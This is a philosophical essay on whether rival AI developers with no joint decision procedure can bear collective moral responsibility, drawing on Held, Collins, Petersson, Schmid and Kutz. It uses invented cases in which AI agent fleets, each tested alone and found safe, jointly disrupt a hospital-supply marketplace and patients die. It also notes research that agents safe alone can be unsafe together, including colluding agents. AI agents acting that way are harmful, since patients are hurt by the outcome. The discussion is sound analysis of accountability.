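# Whether an unorganized set of competing AI developers can bear collective moral responsibility

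## The question and the concepts it needs

Collective moral responsibility is the responsibility that a group, as distinct from any one of its members, bears for something it did or failed to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it exists. The usual examples are nations, corporations and mobs, and the hardest cases are groups with no organization, such as strangers who happen to witness the same accident. Companies that build advanced AI models ("developers") may be another example. They are rivals, and if they have no way of making joint decisions, they are more like the strangers than like a corporation. Yet some harms could occur only through the actions or omissions of several developers. The question is whether the set of developers can deserve blame for such a harm or have an obligation to prevent it, and, if not, what each company is responsible for.

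### Two cases

Suppose that three rival developers, A, B and C, each release a fleet of AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and plans again. Each developer tests its own fleet alone and finds it safe. All three fleets then buy medical supplies for hospitals in the same online marketplace. One fleet alone would barely change the marketplace, but two or more change it so much that the tests no longer hold. The agents react to one another's orders, supplies go to the wrong places, and patients die for lack of drugs. This is the joint harm case. Since two fleets are enough to cause the harm, each developer can truthfully say that the patients would have died even if it had stayed out. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

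The case is invented, but its main assumption has support. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe together. In its simplest construction, one agent only sends a message, and the other does nothing dangerous until that message arrives. The paper also proves that no list of approved agents could settle which pairs are safe. These results establish what is possible, but they don't indicate how often commercial agents would be unsafe together.

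A more practical reason comes from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). It describes a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other such agents. Six months later, it may face dozens, from many providers, all competing for the same scarce slots. Releasing agents changes the conditions that the earlier tests assumed, so those tests become outdated. Reid and colleagues concede that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping their shared infrastructure at scale. A survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), also describes the limits of testing agents singly, listing collusion and cascading failures among the dangers that such tests cannot predict.

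In the joint omission case, the same three developers face a danger that a common rule would remove. The rule is a single limit that binds all three, such as a cap on how many agents each runs in the marketplace at once, and the danger remains if only one or two keep to it. No developer can put the rule in place alone, none proposes it, and the harm occurs. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through infrastructure many operators share, which is close to a real counterpart of this case. The mechanisms for a joint halt are familiar from the circuit breakers that suspend trading on financial markets, but no standards body has brought the operators together to build one.

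### Causing a harm, being responsible for it, being obliged to prevent it

The word "responsibility" covers several relations to an outcome. Stephanie Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, separates causal responsibility from two moral kinds. To be causally responsible is only to influence what happens, as a storm can. The first moral kind is moral responsibility, which makes an agent a fit target of blame or praise for something already done or allowed. The second is obligation (Collins says "duty"), which concerns what an agent ought to do from now on.

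An agent can cause a harm and fall short of an obligation without deserving blame. Collins gives the example of someone who pours poison into a friend's glass with good reason to think it is gin. The pourer had an obligation not to poison the friend and owes the friend an apology, but does not deserve blame. Likewise, in the joint harm case, A's fleet helped to cause the deaths, but whether A is to blame for them depends on what A knew or should have known and on what else it could have done.

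Blame and obligation also have different roles. An agent considers its obligations when deciding what to do, whereas blame is a judgment that others make afterwards. Collins therefore warns against assuming that whatever can have obligations can deserve blame, or the reverse. Some philosophers do link the two, because they think nobody deserves blame for an act they had no obligation to avoid. If they are right, an argument that a set of rivals cannot have obligations is also an argument that the set cannot deserve blame; otherwise, the two conclusions need separate arguments.

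"The developers are responsible for the deaths" is also ambiguous about who bears the responsibility. It may mean that developers A, B and C are each responsible for their own part, or that the three together bear a responsibility that is more than those parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts the first reading, on which group responsibility is a sum of individual responsibilities, but they disagree about the second. The philosopher Peter French pointed out that some predicates, such as "disbanded" and "elected a president", can be true of a group but of none of its members. It is less clear that "is to blame" is one of these, since it can also apply to one person.

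The difference matters because individual shares of responsibility may not add up to responsibility for the whole harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say any one of them is responsible for the result. Thompson's remedy was to keep looking for responsible individuals, by asking whether each person helped cause the result and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applied the same two tests to oil spills and bank failures, and rejected the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. If that excuse cleared one official, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be left to blame. But Thompson also conceded that even after everyone at fault has received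 their share of blame, the damage can exceed the sum of those shares. In the joint harm case, the contributors are whole companies, and their shares of blame may fall short of the harm in the same way.

### Which groups are agents

If the three developers had merged before releasing their fleets, most people would readily blame the merged company. Unlike the three rivals, it would have a way of making decisions as a group. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, take an agent to be anything that has goals and beliefs about its surroundings and uses them to decide how to act. A group can qualify if it has a procedure for reaching decisions that differs from the one any member uses alone. The procedure must also assign roles to members, so that the group acts when they perform them.

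An AI developer easily fits this description. Suppose an engineer wants to hold back a fleet for a year and a sales director wants to ship it on Monday. A release committee hears both and decides to ship half the fleet in a month, which neither of them asked for. The engineer then prepares the half-fleet for release. We have to mention the company's decision to explain why, because the engineer wanted to wait a year.

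Some philosophers deny that such a company can deserve blame. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individual persons bear moral responsibility, and he called collective responsibility barbarous. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that groups make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. Collins and Lawford-Smith answer that people can recognize moral reasons that apply to agents other than themselves. If so, people can build a procedure that takes in the reasons that apply to a company and produces decisions that respond to them. This answer seems adequate for companies with boards, safety staff and written policies. Anyone who still agrees with Lewis can also reject collective responsibility for a set of competing developers, since three companies together can hardly deserve blame if no single company can.

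Collins sorts all groups into three kinds, according to how they are organized.

| Kind of group | Joint decision procedure | Shared goal | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes | Not required | A university; the United Kingdom; firms engaged in price-fixing |
| Coalition | No | Yes: each member holds it, this is common knowledge, and members are disposed to work with one another towards it | Environmentalists; the oil lobby |
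| Combination | No | Not in the way a coalition has one | Humankind; the people in a pub |

Collectives are group agents. Coalitions and combinations are unorganized groups, however much their members have in common. A group needs little organization to be a collective. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on where to have lunch are a collective for the afternoon. They may even choose pizza when none of them wants it, because each misjudged what the others would like. Members must be committed, at least tacitly, to abiding by the group's decisions, though they may sometimes act against them.

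Rivals who each want to win do not form a coalition, because their goals conflict. Collins observes that two tennis players may both have the goal of "winning the match", but these goals are incompatible because each wants herself to win. The same is true of bankers who each want only their own bank to survive, and of three developers who each want to lead the market. Such rivals would form only a combination. But they may form a coalition around a different goal. The customers in a café tacitly share the goal that no bomb goes off in it, and developers may share the goal that no catastrophe discredits their industry. If each developer knew that the others held this goal, and if they were disposed to act on one another's moves to achieve it, they would be a coalition around that goal while competing over everything else. Competitors can also form a collective, as the price-fixing firms show,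 and a group can change from one kind to another over time, as protest movements do. In both running cases the developers are not a collective because they have no joint decision procedure. How far this is true of the actual companies is an empirical question.

The members of a group may themselves be groups. Collins uses "individual" to mean any single agent, human or not, so the House of Commons counts as an individual member of the United Kingdom. The individuals in the joint harm case are likewise companies. Most examples in the literature are about people who stumble on an emergency and have a few minutes to act. A company, however, can commission a study, take months to decide, record its reasons and consult them after the staff who wrote them down have left.

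Thompson holds that ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official can be blamed for a mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. After the 2026 warnings about agents that are safe only in isolation, a developer could not easily plead that testing its own fleet was enough.

### Where the blame could fall

One possible answer is that the set of developers is responsible even though it is not an agent. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that this can be true of a random collection of people under certain conditions. This answer is attractive because it assigns responsibility for the whole harm. But it is hard to say whom the blame addresses because, unlike A, B and C, the set has no board that can hear a complaint and change course.

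The difficulty is greater for obligations. Collins argues in *Precis of Group Duties* that only something that can make decisions can have an obligation, because fulfilling an obligation means acting on the reasons behind it. Collins grants that unorganized groups can often bring about results that no member could alone, but holds that this ability is not enough without a capacity to decide.

Another answer is that only the members are responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* says this of loose collections of people, which French called aggregates. Any blame passes to the individual members, with no remainder. This raises the question of how much blame each member receives. If blame is divided by contribution, A and B become less blameworthy when C joins them, which is odd because their conduct hasn't changed. Michael Zimmerman avoids this problem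 by denying that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. On his view, when several people push a boulder onto a passing vehicle, each is fully responsible, however many are pushing. The remainder that troubled Thompson then seems to result from wrongly treating blame as something to be divided.

This answer also needs an account of causation that can handle overdetermined harm. Braham and van Hees supply one in *Voids or Fragmentation*. On their test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that actually obtained and were together sufficient for the outcome. A's fleet and B's fleet both ran, and two fleets are sufficient for the harm, but one is not. A's fleet is therefore a necessary element of that pair, and so a cause of the deaths, even though the deaths would have happened without it. The same reasoning shows that B's and C's fleets are causes too.

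Braham and van Hees set three conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must have causally contributed to the outcome, must be capable of planning and of telling right from wrong, and must have had a reasonable alternative that would have made it less likely to contribute. They have human beings in mind, but a company that counts as an agent can meet these conditions too. A could have kept its fleet out of the marketplace. If it knew the risk, as Braham and van Hees assume the agents in their model do, A is responsible for the deaths, and so are B and C.

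The remaining answer is that no one is responsible for part of the harm. This is a responsibility gap, or what Braham and van Hees call a void. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, since neither had a choice that made it less likely. Braham and van Hees prove that, in a large class of situations where no single agent controls the outcome, gaps can be ruled out only if responsibility is allowed to fragment, so that different agents are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example of a hiring committee, one member is responsible for the appointment of a man and another for the appointment of a theorist, though the same person was hired.

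A gap in responsibility is more likely in the joint omission case than in the joint harm case. A developer that capped its own fleet would no longer be one of those whose inaction let the danger continue, so in that sense it had an alternative. But it would lose business and, unless the other two also capped their fleets, would save nobody. If it is unreasonable to ask a company to lose business for no result, the condition about alternatives fails for A, and for B and C by the same reasoning. All three would then be excused for not capping their fleets alone, and any remaining blame would have to be for failing to do something else each could have done, such as proposing the common rule.

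## Held's 1970 case for blaming an unorganized group

Much of the debate over blaming unorganized groups goes back to Held's short 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* She defined a random collection as a set of people who have some characteristic that distinguishes them from everyone else, but who have no method of reaching decisions beyond those all people have. Schwenkenbecher borrows this definition in *Collective inaction* for what she calls unstructured groups. The word "random" is a little misleading, since the members need not have come together by chance. Three rival developers are in the same business for good reasons, but as long as they lack a joint decision procedure, they fit the definition about as well as the passengers in a subway car.

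### The subway case

Held's passengers are strangers. One of them beats and strangles another to death while the rest watch and do nothing. Held supposes that two or more of the bystanders, acting together, would very probably have subdued the attacker without serious injury to themselves. In that case, she writes, we would hold the collection morally responsible "for its failure to act as a group" (quoted in Schwenkenbecher, *Joint Moral Duties*, 2014).

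Held blames a collection of onlookers only if the action required is obvious to a reasonable person and its expected outcome is clearly favorable. Both conditions hold in the subway car. Anyone can see that someone should pull the attacker away, and the attempt would probably work at little risk. If the attacker had a gun, the outcome would no longer be clearly favorable, and the passengers might have an excuse. Doan points out in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency* that "duty to rescue" laws, which several European countries and ten American states had by 1998, tend to set similar conditions.

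Held also requires that responsible agents be aware of the nature of what they do. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) recounts two of Held's examples. Someone who throws an explosive through the window of a house is responsible for killing the occupant, even if they thought nobody was home, but someone who rings a doorbell is not responsible for a death if, unknown to them, the bell sets off a bomb. Held thinks that a collection can also be aware in this sense, and that this requires no awareness beyond that of its members. We can say that the passengers knew a person was dying without asking each of them what they saw.

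Some retellings, including Schmid's, make the attacker too strong for any one passenger to stop, which Schmid notes is a departure from Held's example. The change seems to be an improvement, because a passenger who could safely have stopped the attack alone already deserves blame as an individual, and we don't need the group to explain why. It also gives the case the same structure as the joint omission case.

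Held's conclusion is weaker than it looks in one respect. According to Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, she suggests at the end of her list of conditions for responsibility that an agent who meets them deserves blame, but then says that she will not use this suggestion. Petersson thinks that philosophers who separate responsibility from blame in this way risk making responsibility "toothless". Later writers, whether or not they agree with Held, have mostly taken her examples to be about blame, and the objections below make sense only on that reading.

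### When the right action is not obvious

In another of Held's examples, the bystanders do try to help, but none of them can rescue an injured person alone, and they cannot agree on how to do it together. The victim bleeds to death while they argue. Held blames them for failing to settle on a way of deciding, but not for failing to carry out a particular rescue, because no particular rescue was obvious.

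Held extends this reasoning to politics. If a reasonable person judges that overthrowing a political system is obviously the right thing to do, that person may feel responsible for the failure of the collection they belong to, such as the country's inhabitants, to overthrow it. But if it is obvious only that something must change, and not what, the person may feel responsible for the collection's failure to do something "quite different", as Held puts it in a passage that Doan quotes, namely to turn itself into a group that can decide such questions.

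Held can therefore blame an unorganized group for failing to act and for failing to organize. Blaming it for failing to organize requires only that people could see they needed a way to work out and agree on what to do, even if none of them knew the answer.

Held argues that if a collection is responsible for failing to do something, every member is responsible for that failure, perhaps in very different proportions. Later in the paper, she allows that all the members may be responsible for not turning the collection into an organized group, although none of them is responsible for not doing what such a group should have done. The two statements are consistent if the collection's own fault in the later passage was its failure to organize. Held kept to this view in 1998, when she wrote that responsibility is distributed among people on a riverbank who watch someone drown, whereas states and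 corporations are among the first candidates for group responsibility. Radenovic (2024) finds this division too hasty, because ethnic and national groups have no clear decision procedure but are not random gatherings either. An industry is a similar in-between case, since its members did not come together by chance.

### Were the strangers really unorganized?

Stanley Bates replied in 1971 that Held's strangers are more organized than she suggests. According to Petersson, Bates objected that all of Held's thought experiments concern groups that have at least an informal decision procedure and discuss what they might do together. If so, Held has shown only that slightly organized groups can deserve blame, which is much less surprising.

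Held could answer that a random collection, by her definition, lacks only a decision method beyond those that all people have. All people can talk, point and shout, so being able to call for help across a subway car doesn't make the passengers organized in her sense. But Bates could reply with Collins's example of three friends at the beach, who become a group agent just by talking about lunch. The people arguing over the bleeding victim differ from the friends mainly in that they never agree. At the low end, having a decision procedure seems to be a matter of degree, and the groups in Held's examples have a minimal one. Bates's objection therefore narrows Held's claim to groups whose members can at least communicate. Rival developers can easily do that, so the narrower claim still covers them.

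David Copp objected to Larry May's version of the view in 1991, arguing that a collective cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the characteristics that collective action requires. If this means that the group must already have been organized, it rules out Held's claim from the start and seems too strict, because strangers sometimes act together without any organization. Schwenkenbecher describes a film from 2011 in which passers-by find a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car. Their first attempt to lift the car fails because there are too few of them, but then eight of them lift it together and save him. They did this without becoming a group agent. It was enough that each intended that they lift the car together, that each intended to do their own part because they believed the others would do theirs, and that all of this was common belief among them. Philip Pettit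 and David Schweikard give roughly these conditions for joint action.

If Copp means only that the members must have been able to act together, Held can agree, because her condition that two or more passengers would probably have succeeded already assumes it. Schwenkenbecher describes this ability as what several agents "jointly can" do. The eight passers-by could together lift the car that none of them could lift alone. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, denies that this joint ability belongs to anything that can have an obligation. But Copp's objection is about blame, and on this weaker reading it adds little to what Held already requires.

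May defended Held in 1990 with an example of bystanders who let a child drown when they could have saved it together. He also distinguished collective omission from collective inaction. In a collective omission, the group chooses together not to act. In collective inaction, a collection of people fails to act as a group when it could have, and nobody has chosen this on the group's behalf. In May's terms, the joint omission case is collective inaction, because the three developers never decided together to go without a common rule.

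Schwenkenbecher amends May's account in a way that suits rival companies. May treats collective inaction as unintentional, but it can result from deliberate choices by the members. Each developer may decide, after a board discussion, not to cap its fleet, without anyone deciding that there should be no common rule. On her account, a group's not doing something counts as inaction only if it was feasible for them together, and if each member had sufficient reason to contribute or others could reasonably expect them to. This excludes cases such as her and her reader not founding a community choir in Vladivostok, which nobody would call a failure. The lack of a common cap on agents in a marketplace for hospital supplies meets the test if the developers knew of the danger and could have agreed on a number. She adds that a group can be inactive in this sense even if only one member fails to do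 its part, so one developer's refusal would be enough.

### Blame without fault

Torbjörn Tännsjö went further than Held or May. In *The Myth of Innocence* (2007), he argues that collectivities act, can be guilty, and can sometimes be punished to good effect. He counts the whole populations of open and democratic states among them. This looks unfair to people who never chose to do anything wrong, but Tännsjö compares it to strict liability, the legal rule that people must answer for damage they cause, regardless of fault or intention. If the law may treat anyone this way, he thinks, it may certainly do the same to collectivities whose actions have disastrous consequences.

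Petersson replies with an example in which a girder has fallen on someone and it takes two people to lift it. If any two people had lifted it together, the victim would have lived. The death depended on every pair of people who didn't lift it, so under strict liability every such pair would be liable for it. Courts usually also require that the damage was foreseeable and the causal chain short. Petersson argues that even then, many pairs who did nothing blameworthy would be liable. Most of us would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to.

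The analogy also does not answer the complaint about unfairness. Strict liability is used almost entirely in the law of compensation, where courts set guilt aside because the aim is to repair or prevent damage. A government might well have good reason to make three developers pay for deaths that their fleets caused together, without asking who was at fault, just as it may make a manufacturer pay for an unsafe product. Doing so would settle who should bear the cost but leave open whether the developers were to blame. Petersson says much the same about sanctions against nations, which he thinks could be justified even if the nation is not morally responsible for the harm.

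Tännsjö also offers a way to treat any set of people as an agent. The set's action is the sum of what its members do, and we can represent its beliefs and desires as a vector listing each member's. Once we know the vector, he says, we can explain what the collectivity does. Petersson objects that what a group decides depends on how it decides as well as on what its members think. Suppose, for example, that the developers should adopt a cap only if the danger is real and a cap would remove it, and that they hold the following opinions.

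| | Is the danger real? | Would a cap remove it? | Adopt the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three adopt the cap if they vote on the two questions and then draw the conclusion, but reject it if they vote directly on the cap. Their opinions don't settle which vote counts. Adding each developer's opinion about how to vote wouldn't necessarily settle this, because those opinions could conflict in the same way, and so on without end. Petersson concludes that a list of attitudes doesn't determine the group's decision. This applies especially to groups that have no decision procedure.

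Petersson also points out that if nobody prevented a harm, the set of people who didn't prevent it has no limit. The three companies failed to stop the deaths, but so did cloud providers, the marketplace's owner and the regulator. If causal involvement is the only test, it is hard to justify limiting the group to the developers, even though there are only three of them and they run the fleets.

### Petersson's weaker notion of a group agent

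Petersson thinks moral blame requires an agent, but the agent can be much less organized than a company, so he leaves room for blaming some unorganized groups. We often explain events by a thing's powers without knowing how it is built, as when we say that acid acts on metal. We can think of a set of people in the same way, as a single unit that can lift a girder. For Petersson, a group's failure is a joint omission only if members thinking of the group this way helps to explain the failure. They must have considered what the group could do and acted wrongly with regard to those options. They don't need a decision procedure. Some stricter theories also require each member to intend that the others see the act as collective, but Petersson doesn't.

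He tests the idea on three versions of the girder case. In all of them, only you and I know about the accident.

If we had no way of communicating, we don't deserve blame, either individually or as a pair, because we could never have begun the joint action that could have saved the victim.

Either of us who refused to think about what we could do together is to blame as an individual. Petersson draws here on the philosopher Donald Regan, who held that people should cooperate with whoever else is willing and should not treat other people's behavior as fixed.

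If we agreed that a sudden pull would free the victim, but argued about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until it was too late, the group itself may be responsible. We were both thinking about what we could do as a pair. This is close to Held's example of people who argue while a victim bleeds.

These distinctions give a different verdict on the developers from Held's. If nobody in the joint omission case proposes a rule because each developer considered only its own options, the case resembles the one in which we refused to think about what we could do together. Petersson would then blame each developer separately, not the set. But suppose the three companies had met, agreed that the marketplace needed a cap, and spent six months arguing over whether it should be a thousand agents or ten thousand. Then they would resemble the pair who could not agree on the count, and the set might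 deserve blame.

The companies that took the problem more seriously don't necessarily deserve more blame overall, though it seems odd that they are the ones that end up with collective blame. In the version where nobody thinks about the group, each developer is individually responsible for not seeking cooperation. When they argue instead, perhaps no developer's conduct made a difference on its own, because the other two were so stubborn, and Petersson's collective blame applies to a failure for which nobody would otherwise be responsible. He calls the members "co-responsible", meaning that the result of what the group did compromises them morally even if none of them made an intentional contribution that affected it.

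Petersson is also cautious about large groups. Held and Tännsjö apply their conclusions to whole populations, such as people who fail to overthrow a regime. Petersson imagines a country where some of the inhabitants are shepherds who know nothing of politics and have no idea what they could achieve by organizing. It would be absurd to blame them for not organizing. People who could have started others thinking about what "we" can do are individually responsible if they didn't try, and who could have done this depends on things like leadership skills. By the same reasoning, if no developer made a proposal, the one whose proposal the others would have taken most seriously is the most responsible.

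### Knowing what to do together

Hans Bernhard Schmid agrees with Held that we would blame the passengers as a group, but he rejects the way she passes this blame on to each of them. He argues that no passenger is responsible for failing to intervene alone, since nobody has to take on a stronger attacker without help. Nor is any passenger responsible for failing to subdue the attacker, since none of them could have done it alone. Each may well be responsible for failing to gather the others, but that is a different failure, and blaming everyone for it still leaves nobody to blame for not stopping the attack. In a seminar introduction, Schmid (2017) calls this a responsibility gap.

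Schmid also describes a passenger who does everything right. You call the police and ask the other passengers to help you stop the attack, but they look away. The attack continues until the next station, and the victim suffers harm that two people could have prevented. The passengers, including you, have failed to act as a group. Yet you don't deserve even a small share of the blame, so the group's responsibility cannot consist in every member being responsible, which is what Held thought. Schmid also denies that only the other passengers failed, because they should have acted with you rather than without you.

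A developer that proposes a common rule and gets no reply is in your position. If Held's principle about members were correct, that developer would share responsibility for the lack of a rule with the companies that ignored its proposal. This seems wrong, and it would remove one of a company's reasons to make the proposal.

In 2015, Sara Rachel Chant proposed a more radical solution, using a case that resembles a commercial race. Three people are in a standoff in which A holds a gun on B, B on C, and C on A. They could save a nearby child who is dying of thirst if each gave up the last sip of water in their flask, but if any of them lowered their gun, chaos would follow and anyone might get shot. Chant concludes that no individual is responsible for the child's death but that the three together are, even though they are not a group agent. Schmid finds the case striking, but asks what makes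 the failure to save the child the collection's own failure. We blame agents for what they themselves do or fail to do, so if the three together are not an agent in any sense, Chant needs some other explanation of why the failure is theirs.

Schmid's own explanation starts from Held's condition about awareness. He thinks you have to know that you are the one doing wrong, not just that someone is. He adapts a story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus, saw a shabby man opposite, and failed to realize that he was looking at his own reflection. In Schmid's version, the man in the mirror is blocking an elderly person's way, and Mach can see that this is wrong without knowing that he should move. Schmid then extends the case to a group. The passengers in a subway car look out at an unlit train running alongside. Their own car is reflected in its windows, and they see a bully beating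 someone while the other passengers stare out of the window. They are outraged at these people, without realizing that they are looking at themselves.

The passengers lack the knowledge that "we are the ones who should act." Schmid calls this plural self-awareness, and says that individuals have it together, with no extra mind above them. If the members of a random collection have it, or should have had it, they are already a group agent, even before they organize, and they deserve blame together when they fail. They do need joint attention, which means that each is aware of the emergency together with the others. If you and I are among them, and I refuse to help while you try to gather the group, the failure is still ours, but the blame for it transfers to me and you are not to blame.

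When Schmid presented this view in Belgrade, the philosopher Miljana Milojević raised a difficulty. She distinguished the responsibility to form a group from the responsibility the group would then have to act. If people never form the group, it seems that no agent exists to bear the second responsibility. Schmid would reply that the passengers' shared awareness of what they should do already made them an agent. This reply assumes that shared awareness can serve the same function as decision procedures in companies, and there is some reason to doubt that. Two passengers who exchange a glance over a dying victim may know at once what they should do together, but three companies are more likely to resemble the passengers watching the reflection. Each may publish warnings about a race in which developers release AI agents too quickly, and describe the race as something other companies are doing.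 To have the awareness Schmid describes, each would have to see the race as a problem that belongs to all three and that they must solve together. Companies could do this, but competition gives them reasons to avoid it.

### The joint omission case under Held's conditions

The developers in the joint omission case are unorganized, and after the warnings of 2026 they should be aware of the danger, so they meet these parts of Held's account. Her requirement of a clearly favorable outcome is harder to apply. The joint action would succeed, since the danger disappears if all three developers adopt the cap. But the cap needs every developer, whereas two passengers are enough in the subway car. Suppose five passengers are looking on and each would independently join in with a probability of one half. The chance that at least two join in is about 81 percent. If each of the three developers would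 independently accept the cap with the same probability, the chance that all of them do is 12.5 percent. Held asks whether the action would have worked if the group had taken it, and both the passengers and the developers pass that test. But a developer deciding whether to make the effort will also care how likely it is that all three will accept the cap.

A cap is also less risky for a company if its rivals adopt it too. None of the three then loses ground to the others, though all of them may sell less and a fourth company might enter the market. Their losses from acting together are probably small compared with the deaths of patients. They are worse than a few bruises, but Held requires only that the outcome be clearly favorable. The developers also have less claim to leniency than the passengers do, because they released the fleets that created the danger. As Doan observes, the standard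 examples are all about innocent bystanders who have nothing to do with the danger until they fail to prevent it.

Obviousness is the condition that is hard to meet here. The case stipulates that a common cap would remove the danger, but the companies don't know that. Suppose A wants a cap, B wants the three fleets tested together before release, and C wants a shared mechanism that can halt all of them at once. Each has a plausible argument for its own proposal and doubts about the other two. A reasonable person would not find any one of these remedies obvious, so Held could not blame the developers for failing to adopt the cap, even if it would have worked.

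Doan thinks this is a general weakness in the literature Held inspired. He calls its method "the *Seinfeld* paradigm", after the sitcom's last episode, in which a court jails four friends for joking about a carjacking when they could have helped the victim. In the usual examples, one obvious, low-risk joint action solves the problem. With climate change and global poverty, however, the people involved often don't know what would work. Doan argues that if we can blame a group only once a solution is clear, we excuse it from the problems that most require people to organize. He adds that Held and her followers have never properly defended this condition, and that it seems natural only to someone who thinks about responsibility as a judge would.

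This objection is strong against the charge of failing to act but weaker against the charge of failing to organize. Doan says that defenders of the usual approach must either misdescribe such problems or admit that unorganized groups have no responsibility to activate themselves. But Held asserts that they do have this responsibility when it is clear that something must be done but unclear what. For A, B and C, the obvious step is to find a way to choose between a cap, joint tests and a halt mechanism, and each company can see the need for this without knowing which remedy is best. They could meet, hear the evidence for each remedy and agree in advance to accept a majority vote or an arbitrator's decision.

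Some disagreement would defeat this charge too. If C doubted, with good reason, that there was any danger, it would not be obvious to C that the three needed a way of deciding anything. A doubt that no reasonable person would share is no excuse, since Held's standard is what a reasonable person would find obvious. It is also easy for a developer to propose a meeting, but harder to promise to obey the result, especially if it expects to lose the vote. So the charge is most secure against a company that never even proposed talks.

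The charge of failing to organize can also be made against each company separately. A, B and C can each propose talks or answer a rival's proposal alone, and Held herself allows that each member of a collection may be responsible for not taking such steps. Blaming the set as well requires a further argument. For Petersson, it would depend on whether the companies had been considering what they could do as a group, and for Schmid, on whether they knew, or should have known, that the problem was theirs jointly. Companies that negotiated for a year and then let the talks collapse might meet both tests. If they had never spoken, they would probably fail Petersson's test, and he would then blame each company for its own failure to speak.

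## Kutz's 2000 theory of complicity and whether rivals take part in anything together

Held and her critics ask whether a group can deserve blame, while Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, asks how one member can be answerable for what the whole group does. His answer, in *Complicity* (2000), doesn't require the group to be an agent. If it covers rival developers, then A, B and C could each answer for all the deaths in the joint harm case, even though they have no way of deciding anything together.

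### The Complicity Principle

Kutz finds two principles in common-sense thinking about individual conduct. Under the Individual Difference Principle, I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it occurred, and under the Control Principle, I am accountable only for events over which I have control. In a large group, it may be true of every member that the harm would have happened anyway and that they could not have stopped it. If both principles hold without exception, nobody is accountable for such a harm.

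Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, conflicts with both. Its basis is that I must answer for other people's acts "when I intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". Its object is the harm or wrong that we do together, for which I am accountable "independently of the actual difference I make".

For Kutz, people participate intentionally when they act on a participatory intention, which he defines as "an intention to do my part of a collective act". My part is the task I ought to perform if we are to reach a goal we share. The intention belongs to one person, but nobody could describe its aim without mentioning the group. Suppose we plan a picnic, and I buy the cheese while you buy the wine. Kutz would call me the exclusive author of the cheese purchase, because I did it alone. But we are both inclusive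 authors of the picnic, since each of us went shopping for its sake. The goal I was working towards ties me to the picnic, whatever my cheese contributed to it. Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and Responsibility for State Injustices*, adds that I can have had a vicious fight only because we had one, yet I may still be ashamed of it.

Kutz's best-known case is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Peter Levine, who heard him present the book, gives the figures in a blog post, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*: 1,000 aircraft, 8,000 crewmen and probably 35,000 civilian deaths in one night. Levine writes that exactly as many people would have died if 999 bombers had flown. Each crewman can therefore say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome. But each flew in order to do his part in the raid, which satisfies the basis of the principle, and its object is the whole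 firestorm. Levine would not accuse any single crewman of homicide, but he thinks a crewman who didn't care about the deaths because he hadn't changed their number would be morally defective. He also thinks someone who spent the night at home in Iowa has no such connection to the deaths.

Accountability in this sense is wider than blame. Levine's list of what the crewmen owe includes regret, remembrance, confession and perhaps support for peace with postwar Germany. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, the book's fifth chapter, treats a participatory intention as a threshold for accountability. Anyone who has one is accountable in some form, and the form depends on how the agents, victims and onlookers are related to one another. This helps with an objection from Margaret Gilbert, reported by Lawson (2013) in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*. Gilbert argues that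 the principle is absurd if it lets us blame any one crewman for destroying a city, and that we learn very little from it if it means only that onlookers may reproach him for the destruction. Kutz can say that each man is accountable for the whole raid, but that a commander and a gunner are accountable in different ways.

Dresden may not need a special principle. If 900 aircraft would have been enough for the firestorm, each aircraft is a cause of the deaths on Braham and van Hees's causal test, just as A's fleet is in the joint harm case. Kutz's principle is needed for a crewman whose bombs all fell in a field. He caused none of the deaths on any test, but Kutz would hold him accountable too, because he flew with the same intention as the others.

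### How little the members must share

Kutz's theory of joint action requires only that each member intends to do a part and that the members' goals overlap, meaning that at least one outcome would satisfy all of them. They need not even know who else is taking part. Other philosophers require more. Michael Bratman thinks that our intentions must interlock, so that each of us intends the other's intention to succeed. Gilbert's example is two people on a walk, who match their paces and watch for hints that the other would like to turn. Kutz agrees that a walk is like this, but denies that all joint action is.

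Kutz's reasons are partly moral. Lawson explains that a stricter account would let off people who say they were only doing their job, and members of crime syndicates that deliberately keep each person's task separate. Participants also do not have to like the goal. One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. Another is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there can be understood only as a contribution to her funder's project.

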